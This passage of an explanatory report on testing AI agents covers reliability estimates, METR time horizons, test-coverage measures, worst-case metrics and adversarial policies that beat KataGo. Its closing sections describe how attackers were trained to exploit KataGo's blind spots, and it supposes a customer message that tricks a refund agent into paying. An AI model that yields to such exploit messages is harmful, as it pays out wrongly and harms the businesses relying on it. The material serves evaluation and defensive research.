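| 1 | 412 (pass) | 458 (fail) | 455 (fail) |
| 2 | 414 (pass) | 419 (pass) | 422 (pass) |
| 5 | 420 (pass) | 417 (pass) | 404 (pass) |

The undisturbed setting fails with a bound of 0.0513, while the setting with the longest delay and the most noise passes with 0.0454. Taken literally, these results mean the car may drive only when its controls are delayed and noisy.

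Chance could produce such a result. A setting passes with roughly 450 failures or fewer, and all of these counts are close to that threshold. If the true failure rate is 4.6%, a count from 10,000 episodes typically differs from its expected value by about 21. GS and colleagues reran the undisturbed setting for two other grids and got 481 and 459 failures, compared with 460 here. In the same policy's grid of adversarial perturbations, two settings pass and seven fail, in no visible order. The nine counts vary no more than they would if every setting had the same failure rate, so the boundary in that grid is probably noise.

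Chance may not explain all the differences in the delay grid, though. The settings with a delay average 425 failures and those without average 467, a gap of about three standard errors. Two other car policies clearly improved when their actions were delayed. Their failure rates fell from about 20% without a delay to 12–13% with a five-step delay. It is unclear why a delay would help. GS and colleagues write that the best car policy is unreliable under delay, although it passes seven of the nine delayed settings. They may have been referring to its average reward, which fell from 23.4 to 18.6 at the longest delay.

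A "fail" here means only that the tests didn't show that the failure rate is below 5%. The three undisturbed runs together have 1,400 failures in 30,000 episodes, or 4.7%, and pooling them would bring the upper bound just under the limit. A better map would have three labels: inside if the upper bound is below the limit, outside if a matching lower bound is above it, and undecided otherwise. All 12 settings in the table have observed rates below 5%, so the five that fail would be undecided.

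### Task length as the only axis

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes what is in effect an envelope with one axis, task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how success falls as tasks get longer. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs for it, though the agent may take much less. The set has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of their successful attempts, then runs each model six times on every task.

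The results give a scatter of successes and failures, through which METR draws a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four. It has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h₅₀)ᵇ)

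where P(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, h₅₀ is the length at which it equals one half, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. METR calls h₅₀ the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. If the shop tolerated a 20% failure rate, its envelope on this axis would be every task up to the 80% horizon.

METR's newest horizons are for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes (reported as over three hours in Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shrinks the envelope by a factor of at least five.

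The same curve also implies a 99% horizon. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (t / h₅₀)ᵇ equals 1/4. With a 50% horizon of 960 minutes and an 80% horizon of 186 minutes, b is about 0.84. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, so the term must equal 1/99, which makes t about 4 minutes. If the 50% horizon were really 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would drop below 2 minutes. It would make no sense to conclude from this that a model that improved at long tasks had become worse at short ones.

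The 4-minute figure comes from the formula and isn't evidence of how the model performs on four-minute tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because broken tasks could easily distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, that task accounts for the entire 1% of permitted failures. Measurements on long tasks are also weak. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the *February 2026 progress report* describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That may be right, but a growth rate doesn't tell the shop how long a task it can safely delegate today. The section "When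 test results do not carry over to use" discusses the effect of cheating on these figures.

### Where envelopes mislead

A performance envelope covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Kim trained GR00T N1.6, an Nvidia model that controls robots from camera images and instructions, on a standard set of tasks. It succeeded in 97.65% of episodes in the simulator that normally hosts those tasks and in none of 68 scenarios in another simulator. The choice of simulator, which nobody would list as an operating condition, seems to matter more here than any condition they would list. However, all seven learned models that Kim tried scored zero in the second simulator, while a hand-written script scored 100%, so a fault in how the test connected to the models could also have caused the zero scores.

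An agent that can handle each of two conditions alone may fail when they occur together. In the CORE-RL tests, the best walker passed when the adversarial perturbation affected only its sensors (3.1% failures) or only its actions (3.5%), but failed when it affected both (6.4%). Each disturbance used up part of the allowed failure rate. Kim's robot arm shows a stronger interaction, in which the effect of one condition depends on another. According to the fitted boundary, the arm needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56 for an even chance of success with a half-kilogram object and 0.82 with a one-kilogram object. Above about 1.4 kg, no friction in the tested range is enough. A statement such as "works at friction above 0.6" is therefore incomplete without the mass. Kim searched for the boundary region along each axis separately, averaging over the others, which can miss failures that occur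 only when conditions combine.

Failures may also form pockets deep inside the boundary. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can't tell from length alone which third a new task belongs to. The same problem arises within a single cell. Suppose the agent always fails on requests involving gift cards, and these make up 1% of a cell. A random sample of 149 requests has a 22% chance of containing none of them. It can even be correct to pass the cell, since its failure rate is only 1%, although every customer with a gift card gets the wrong answer. Concentrating tests near the boundary makes such pockets harder to find, so some tests should go to randomly chosen contexts well inside it.

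Finally, a correct performance envelope doesn't help an agent that can't tell whether it is inside it. Monitoring software can catch some of these cases. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot's observations look unfamiliar and its choice of action is also unusually uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures. Raising the alarm on either sign alone catches more failures but also stops more runs that would have succeeded. The section "Whether an agent can recognise the limits of its competence" covers what an agent should do near the boundary. The shop can avoid part of the problem by writing its operational design domain in terms of conditions that ordinary software can check before the agent starts. For example, it could specify "receipts that match an order in our records" instead of "genuine receipts only",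 which is no use if the agent can't recognise a forgery.

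## Test coverage: how much of the possible has been tried

A random sample can easily miss the gift-card requests that the refund agent always gets wrong. Test coverage is a way to look for such omissions. The evaluator lists the items that the tests ought to exercise and calculates

coverage = items that at least one test exercised / items on the list

A coverage figure means little without the list of possibilities it is measured against. If the refund agent has ten tools and the shop's tests lead it to use three of them, its tool coverage is 30%. The same tests might cover every type of claim but very few of the sequences in which the agent could call its tools. Tool coverage is the simplest of five measures in *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing language-model agents. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that this measure counts one trivial call to a tool as much as a wide range of calls.

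Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, shouldn't depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum, so that testers can tell when to stop. Measuring coverage as the share of a fixed list that has been tested meets these requirements. A prominent 2023 measure for neural networks, which uses the variance of the numbers inside the network, fails all three. Two tests that produce +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the score varied by up to 10.42%.

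### Code and neurons

For ordinary software, the list usually consists of parts of the program. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the program's yes-or-no decisions that occurred. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run, so an unexecuted line is a good reason to write another test.

Code coverage doesn't work for a neural network, which runs the same few lines of arithmetic on every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that in most of the systems it tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small units that each combine numbers from other units and output a number. The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. This share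 depends heavily on t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage falls from 67% to 17% when t rises from 0 to 0.75.

DeepXplore also uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It starts with an ordinary input, such as a photo of a road, and changes it step by step to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same job disagree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the photo. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the photo was slightly darker.

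Other researchers soon refined the measure. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, define the main variants:

| Measure | Items on the list |
|---|---|
| k-multisection | k equal slices of each neuron's output range during training |
| Boundary | Outputs below and above that range, for each neuron |
| Strong activation | Outputs above that range, for each neuron |
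| Top-k | Neurons, which count once they are among the k most active in their layer |
| Surprise | Bands of difference between the network's internal response to a test and its responses to training data |

### Does neuron coverage find faults?

All these measures help find faults only if tests with higher coverage reveal more errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, identifies this as the field's underlying assumption but still lists the link between coverage and testing goals as an open problem. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from generating the test inputs by adversarial search, a deliberate hunt for inputs that make the network fail.

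Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test suites with higher coverage, meaning those that activate more of a network's neurons, contain more successful attacks. They used eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They took two standard attack algorithms, which alter an image until the network's output is wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. The correlation between coverage and successful attacks was strongly positive in only 2 of 64 results and negative in 33. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural images.

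The researchers conclude that raising neuron coverage is likely to harm fault detection. But 33 is about half of 64, roughly what we would expect if coverage and fault detection were unrelated and the count includes weak correlations. The study is therefore better evidence that neuron coverage doesn't help than that it does harm. The researchers also counted only successful attacks as faults, so the study doesn't show how coverage relates to mistakes on ordinary inputs. Yan and colleagues retrained eight models on examples generated at different levels of coverage, and found that higher coverage didn't steadily make a model more robust to attack.

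Neuron coverage looked no better in an early study of agents. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network activated 95% of its neurons on average during training and the other 86%, but in testing the first reached the top in 42% of episodes and the second in 77%. The correlation between coverage and reward was −0.06 in the first network and −0.56 in the second. The study was small and preliminary, and it compared coverage with how well the networks drove, not with how many failures the tests found. Tests that activate more neurons could still find more failures.

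Neuron coverage is now mainly of historical interest for deciding whether an agent may act. A company that uses a language model through another company's API can't measure it anyway, because it has no access to the neurons' activations.

It can, however, measure coverage of the software around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well existing tests exercise the parts of this software that depend on the model's output. It counted a yes-or-no condition in the code as fully covered if the tests produced both answers. Of the 165 conditions that handle tool actions, the tests fully covered only 63 and produced neither answer for 64. Of the 30 conditions that enforce rules, they fully covered 15. The shop's refund limit is a condition of this second kind. If every test request is below the limit, the tests never show whether the software would block a larger one.

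*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) draws its list of items to test from a diagram of the agents, the tools each may or may not use, and the agents each may delegate work to. Its benchmarks contain 49 agents and 47 tools, which give 403 items to test. Such a list omits the order of events within an episode. Defining coverage for whole sequences of steps remains an open problem, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

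### States and transitions

The list can also consist of the situations the policy gets into. In a simple game with a finite number of positions, state coverage is the share of positions the tests reached, and transition coverage is the share of possible moves between positions that the tests included.

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the evaluator has to divide them into cells, and the number of cells grows as quickly as in a performance envelope. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that crosses rough ground, 15 numbers describe the start of each test. Dividing each number into ten ranges would make 10¹⁵ cells, so a million tests would cover at most a billionth of them. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that training in a randomised simulator may leave gaps for the same reason. In practice, testers use state coverage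 as a guide, favouring tests that reach states unlike those already visited.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared this strategy with others. They ran five automatic test generators and plain random testing for 12 hours each on Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and the driving simulator CARLA, and repeated everything five times. A crash counted only if a separately trained and more robust policy could complete the task from the same start, which ruled out impossible starting conditions. These are the averages for three of the six methods:

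| | BipedalWalker: tests | BipedalWalker: crashes | CARLA: tests | CARLA: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| SeqDivFuzz (guided by state coverage) | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |

On BipedalWalker, random testing found 83 times as many crashes as SeqDivFuzz, mainly because it ran 60 times as many tests. The crash rates per test were much closer, at 1.8% for random testing and 1.3% for SeqDivFuzz. The methods ran similar numbers of tests on CARLA because the simulator is slow. SeqDivFuzz found half as many crashes as random testing there, although its results varied widely between runs. MDPFuzz found the most crashes. It originally used a coverage measure to guide its search, but a replication found that simpler rules often worked better, and Kang and colleagues used the updated version.

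A method can get a high crash count by finding the same weakness over and over, so the researchers also grouped similar crashes. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes fell into an average of 8 groups by starting conditions, compared with 2 for random testing. Grouped by how the robot moved, they fell into 2 groups, compared with about 16 for random testing. Which method explores more widely therefore depends on whether crashes are grouped by starting conditions or by movement. Different methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting points, which is a good reason to use more than one.

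### Combinations of factors

Suppose the shop thinks ten factors might affect its agent, such as claim type, payment method and the customer's language, and gives each factor four levels. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to test. But the ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are only 720 pairs of levels to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so a small number of tests can cover them all.

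It takes at least 16 tests, because any two factors have 16 combinations and a test can show only one of them. With exactly 16 tests, no pair could appear twice, and this is possible for at most five factors with four levels each. Ten factors take a few dozen tests in practice. Testers call such a set a covering array. The smallest interesting example has three factors with two levels each, where four tests cover every pair:

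| Test | Claim | Payment | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late parcel | Card | Polite |
| 2 | Late parcel | Gift card | Angry |
| 3 | Damaged item | Card | Angry |
| 4 | Damaged item | Gift card | Polite |

An agent that mishandles every angry customer with a gift card would fail test 2, but one that fails only when an angry customer pays by card for a parcel that arrives late would pass all four tests.

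The general measure is t-way coverage. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a set of tests. A combination is valid if it can occur. The shop would first have to divide order values into bands, because the measure requires continuous factors to be split into levels.

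Covering arrays save less effort than they seem to when compared with testing all million combinations. Thirty random tests would cover about 86% of the pairs, since each test has a 1 in 16 chance of including a given pair, and about 100 would cover nearly all of them. Most of the saving comes from ignoring combinations of three or more values. Thirty tests can include at most 47% of the 7,680 triples, however well the evaluator chooses them.

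Ignoring larger combinations is reasonable if a few factors are enough to trigger most failures, which seems to be true in ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real programs in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of failures. That figure doesn't show that testing pairs alone would find close to 90%, and covering every four-way combination of the shop's factors takes at least 256 tests.

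The assumption is much less certain for learned agents. A programmer typically writes conditions that mention two or three variables, such as "if the order is over $100 and the customer is new", so particular values of those variables are enough to trigger a mistake in the condition. A network's output can depend on thousands of inputs at once, and adversarial changes to an image often exploit this by altering many pixels slightly. There seems to be no count for learned agents comparable to the one for ordinary software. The robot tests described earlier found failures that depended on two conditions, such as an object's mass and its friction, but such tests can't rule out failures that depend on five. Pei and colleagues cite a crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a trailer because of its white colour, its high ride height and the bright sky. Tests that covered every pair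 of conditions might have missed this combination of three.

Each level can also contain clusters of failures that tests miss, as the cells of a performance envelope can, because a level such as "angry" covers thousands of possible messages. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* recommends covering arrays for learned vision systems but notes that testers usually combine them with random sampling, because a fault may appear only when more factors combine than the array covers.

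Combinatorial coverage can also compare two sets of data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a way to measure what share of the combinations in one set are missing from another. The shop could use this to compare last month's real requests with its test requests. If 12% of the pairs in the real requests never appear in the tests, the shop knows which tests to write next, though not how the agent will do on them.

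### Driving scenarios and the ones nobody listed

For automated vehicles, the list usually consists of scenario types within the operational design domain, such as "another car cuts in on a wet motorway". The evaluator can vary the speeds, the lighting and the gap between the cars. Tests can therefore cover every type but almost none of these variations. In the CARLA tests by Kang and colleagues, it takes 66 numbers to describe a single scenario, including its route, its weather and the positions of other vehicles.

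The list of types may also be incomplete, and a coverage figure, like a performance envelope, leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list. Pei and colleagues mention a Google self-driving car that hit a bus because it predicted that the bus would give way. They write that neither this situation nor the Tesla crash was in the company's test set.

But testers can estimate how often unlisted types will turn up. Suppose a vehicle drives 10,000 episodes drawn at random from its operational profile, and when the episodes are later sorted into types, 30 types appear exactly once. To estimate the probability that the next episode will be of a new type, the Good–Turing method divides the number of types seen once by the number of episodes, which here gives 30/10,000, or 0.3%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the formula.

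The estimate works because an episode picked at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one. In 30 of the 10,000 cases, the picked episode's type would not appear among the other 9,999. With 30 types seen once and no more than 30 seen twice, the estimate will typically be off by 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points.

The same reasoning can estimate how many future episodes will be of types with too little testing. The estimated probability that the next episode belongs to a type seen exactly k times is (k + 1) times the number of types seen exactly k + 1 times, divided by the number of episodes. If 20 types appeared twice in 10,000 episodes, the next episode has an estimated 2 × 20/10,000 = 0.4% chance of belonging to a type seen only once. Together with the 0.3% chance of a type never seen, this means that about 0.7% of future episodes would be of types tested at most once. *Blind-Spot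 Mass* (2026) develops this idea for machine learning systems, using a minimum number of examples that each type should have.

The vehicle may handle a new type well, so if the estimate is right, unseen types add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the failure rate. That is minor for a shop that accepts a 5% failure rate, but unseen types could easily account for most of the risk in a vehicle that is allowed to fail only once in a million episodes.

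The estimated chance of meeting a new type of episode also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the episodes. It is zero if all refund requests count as one type, and close to 100% if every wording counts as its own type. The method also requires independent draws from the conditions of use, so it does not apply to tests that somebody designed, and real data often fail to meet this requirement. *Forking* (2026), a study of how language models overfit repeated training text, used a Good–Turing estimate to predict how often new text would continue a short phrase in a way the training text never had. For one length of phrase, the estimates were about 12% to 13% too low, partly because natural text violates the independence assumption. The problem would be worse for a shop at Christmas, or when it starts selling furniture, because the requests it receives would change.

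### From full coverage to reliability

It is tempting to think that an agent that passes tests with 100% coverage must be reliable. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The list includes every kind of situation that the agent will meet.
2. The situations within an item are equivalent, so the agent handles either all of them or none.
3. The tests exercised every item, and the agent passed each time.
4. An agent that passes a test once will pass it again.
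5. Therefore the agent will succeed in use.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premises can all be roughly true for a simple deterministic program. If a program adds a fixed fee to any order below $50, a correct result for a $20 order is good evidence that the result for a $30 order will also be correct, and running the program again on the same order will give the same answer.

For learned agents, premise 4 is often false, as the repeated runs of the airline and research tasks showed. An agent that fails 3% of the time on every item has a 40% chance of passing all 30 tests in a suite. The shop could run each test many times, but it would then be estimating failure rates, and the number of repetitions would matter more than the coverage.

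Premise 2 is just as doubtful. Any reasonable list would count both of the road photos that led a driving network to turn left and then right as "bend in daylight". A longer, finer list would separate them, but a network could still react differently to two photos under the same new item. Good–Turing estimates help with premise 1, but they predict only how often something new will appear, and only if conditions stay the same.

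Coverage also doesn't account for how common each item is. If item i makes up a share qᵢ of the operational profile and the agent succeeds on it with probability rᵢ, the agent's reliability is the sum of qᵢrᵢ over all items. Full coverage provides at least one observation for each rᵢ but no information about the qᵢ. The items missed by a test suite with 90% coverage might therefore make up one request in a thousand or most of the shop's requests.

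Defenders of coverage can accept all of this, because they use coverage to find gaps in a test plan, not to estimate a failure probability. If the tests never made the agent use seven of its ten tools, coverage reveals an important gap that an upper confidence bound would not. High coverage is much less informative than low coverage. Kim and colleagues also write that coverage is not the same as the power to reveal faults, since a single test can expose a fault while covering very little.

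We find this defence convincing as long as nobody sets a coverage target. Testers with a target can meet it by calling each tool once with a trivial request. Complete coverage may be unattainable anyway. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which generates test cases for unsafe use of tools by language-model agents, concludes that a larger budget brings coverage closer to complete but no practical budget makes it complete.

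It makes sense for the shop to start with a covering array of a few dozen requests, so that if the agent fails on some pair of conditions, the shop can find out before paying for hundreds of random episodes. It should leave these results out of its estimate of the failure rate, because with four equally weighted payment methods, gift cards appear in about a quarter of the designed tests even if only 1% of customers use them.

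## Average and worst-case reliability

An agent's average reliability is the sum of its success rates in each context, weighted by how common each context is. Other ways of summarising the same test results can produce a different ranking of two agents.

### Two agents that average 99%

Suppose the shop's requests fall into 100 equally common contexts. Agent C fails 1% of the time in every context. Agent D always fails in one context, gift cards, and never fails in the other 99. In the table, qᵢ is the share of context i in the operational profile, rᵢ is the agent's success rate there, and f is its overall failure rate.

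| Measure | Formula | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ qᵢrᵢ | 99% | 99% |
| Worst group (ten groups of ten contexts) | Lowest value, over groups G, of Σ qᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ qᵢ for i in G | 99% | 90% |
| Worst fraction α of episodes (here 1%) | 1 − f/α, or 0 if f > α | 0% | 0% |
| Worst distribution (no context above five times its usual share) | Lowest value of Σ q′ᵢrᵢ over the allowed profiles q′ | 99% | 95% |
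| Worst context | Lowest rᵢ | 99% | 0% |

D's worst-group rate depends on how the evaluator groups the contexts. It is 98% with two groups of fifty contexts, and 0% if gift cards are their own group. But an evaluator who doesn't suspect a problem with gift cards has no reason to group them separately.

The mean of the worst fraction of outcomes comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk. If F⁻¹(u) is the score that a share u of episodes fall at or below, the measure is

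CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this reduces to the formula in the table, which depends only on the overall failure rate. Pooling the episodes discards which context each one came from, so the formula can't distinguish C from D at any α. Averaging over the worst 1% of contexts instead of episodes does distinguish them, giving a success rate of 99% for C and 0% for D.

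Conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes, is more useful when failures differ in cost. Suppose one agent loses $20 in one episode in 100 and another loses $200 in one episode in 1,000. Both lose 20 cents per episode on average. In the worst 0.1% of episodes, the first loses an average of $20 and the second loses $200. In the worst 1%, both average $20, so an evaluator worried about rare large losses has to choose a small enough fraction. Estimates for small fractions also require a lot of data, since the worst 0.1% of 1,000 episodes is a single episode.

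The worst distribution is the least favourable profile the evaluator considers plausible. If gift cards could rise from 1% to 5% of requests after Christmas, D's reliability could fall to 95%, while C's would stay the same. Worst-case reliability, shown in the last row, is the success rate in the least favourable context of a stated set.

Which agent is better depends on what the shop can do about the failures. If its software can recognise the requests that D gets wrong, the shop can send them to staff, as with agent A earlier, though this wouldn't work for C. But if the shop can't filter out gift card requests, and D's mistake is to pay claims it should refuse, a fraudster who discovers this will succeed every time. Against C, each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, but a fraudster who keeps trying has an even chance of at least one success within 69 attempts. C's high worst-case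 reliability therefore protects the shop only if the shop also limits repeated attempts.

### The argument for the worst case

A learned agent probably does far worse than average in some contexts, and nobody can list them all. The argument for judging agents by their worst case is based on this premise.

People or software may select the contexts in which an agent fails. A fraudster looks for a request that the agent gets wrong and then repeats it. Optimisation can have the same effect without any ill will. If a customer's software writes a thousand versions of a complaint and sends the one most likely to win a refund, it will tend to pick a version that exploits a mistake the agent makes. A failure that occurred in 1% of test episodes could then occur in most episodes once the agent is in use.

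Large deployments also encounter rare contexts even when no one deliberately causes them. A context that comes up once in a million requests will probably never appear in the shop's tests, but an agent that handles ten million requests a year will encounter it about ten times.

Finally, some harms can't be undone. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which a single accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the car's accident rate is higher than one in 100 million miles, the company would do better not to deploy it. If all these premises hold, the average test result is a poor guide to the harm in use, and evaluators should look at the worst context the agent could meet.

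We find this argument strong where someone can choose the contexts the system faces, and weaker elsewhere. A large deployment meets rare contexts only as often as the operational profile predicts, so a correct average already includes those failures. Irreversible harm is a reason to count the full loss from each failure, but an average can do that too. The car company's rule itself compares average losses and benefits. An average is misleading if a single failure could bankrupt the company, because no later episodes could make up for it. ("How reliable is reliable enough" covers how to weigh severity.) But when a fraudster picks the requests, last year's profile no longer describes what will arrive, so the average can be wrong even if we count every loss correctly.

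### The argument for the average

If the set of contexts has no limits, every agent fails somewhere in it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) assume that even the best program for the board game Go has weak spots, because perfect play is far beyond any computer. A champion program and a beginner's program would both lose to a perfect opponent, so comparing their worst cases wouldn't show which one plays better. Similarly, the shop's agent and every rival agent will fail if somebody has falsified the order database.

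Guarding against unlikely cases can also make ordinary service worse. The shop could phone every customer before paying a refund, which would stop some fraud but delay refunds to all honest customers.

The average is also easier to measure than the worst case. Suppose the shop runs agent C 100 times in each of the 100 contexts. C's true failure rate is 1% in every context, but the chance that at least one context will show four or more failures by luck is 84%. The lowest observed success rate therefore makes C look worse than it is. The shop can correct for this by running new episodes in the context with the lowest observed rate and estimating the success rate there from those episodes alone.

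Ranking agents by average performance may also give their correct order on other measures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested how consistently language models evaluate chess positions that a correct evaluator would treat as equivalent. For four of the ways of transforming a position, the models ranked in the same order by consistency as by accuracy, except in the first two places. However, every model commonly gave two equivalent positions evaluations that differed by more than three pawns, so a model's rank doesn't show how badly it can fail.

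### Which contexts belong in the set

Defenders of worst-case measures can reply that the evaluator has to limit the set of cases and justify those limits. Narrowing the set from everything imaginable to everything a real customer could do makes the worst case informative.

Researchers who study image recognition often test worst-case reliability over a norm ball, the set of all images that differ from a given one by at most a fixed amount. This set is easy to define mathematically, but Uesato and colleagues note that many researchers have questioned its practical value. Someone who wants to fool a camera can put up a different sign and doesn't need to keep the change in each pixel small. Uesato and colleagues instead restrict their search to starting conditions that could occur under the distribution the agent trained on.

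The limits should also match what an attacker can do. Wang and colleagues criticise a different attack, which made a Go program play badly by adding two stones to the board, because the altered record implied that the program had chosen a poor move. An attacker able to force the program's moves could have made it resign. Their own attackers could only place a stone or pass, as any player may.

Another way to set a limit is by how much computing power an attack requires. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses three standards for a robust Go program. It should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an attacker to beat it should take a lot of computing power, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses when given more time per move.

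For the shop's refund agent, the set of contexts might include any message, any attached file and several accounts per person, but exclude changes to the order database, which customers can't reach. The shop should base exclusions on what its customers can do and how its systems work. If it excludes contexts because the agent fails in them, any agent will get a good worst-case figure. The shop may still keep the agent out of those contexts, but only if the shop's software can enforce the restriction.

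### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go seems a favourable setting for a system that performs well on average to also perform well in the worst case. KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked, was the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human. It had learned by playing against itself, so one might expect it to have already encountered and fixed its own weaknesses.

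KataGo considers possible continuations before each move, and it plays better with more of these search steps, called "visits". Wang and colleagues let their attacker run KataGo's neural network on any position, but not see the numbers inside it. The attacker was a second network that started random and trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the goal was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random network would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers started with older versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They then increased the number of visits.

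The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until it can't change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker, as the protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one when neither used search.

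The researchers repeated the training against the protected version of KataGo, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

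The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, and it beats KataGo only by exploiting this blind spot. If we treat opponents as contexts and limit them to legal moves, KataGo's worst-case reliability at 4,096 visits was no more than about 3%, although KataGo would beat almost anyone who tried to play well.

The attacker also won some games against two other superhuman programs it had not trained against, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players reproduced the attack against several more programs.

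These results matter for other agents because people can easily copy a trick that took a lot of computing power to find. If one customer discovers a message that makes the refund agent pay and posts it online, the next customer can use it without any computing power. The limit the shop sets on an attacker's resources should therefore account for reusing known tricks as well as finding new ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

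### How far the defences worked

KataGo's developers responded to the attack on the 2022 version by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings, beginning in December 2022. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits. After more training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even though the network now used 4,096 visits.

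Tseng and colleagues then tested three stronger defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of attack and defence, in which KataGo learned to beat each attacker before the researchers trained the next one. The third was a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so the researchers trained a transformer-based program that plays at about the level of top professionals.

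Newly trained attackers beat all three defences, as the table shows. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute where several of the researchers worked.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
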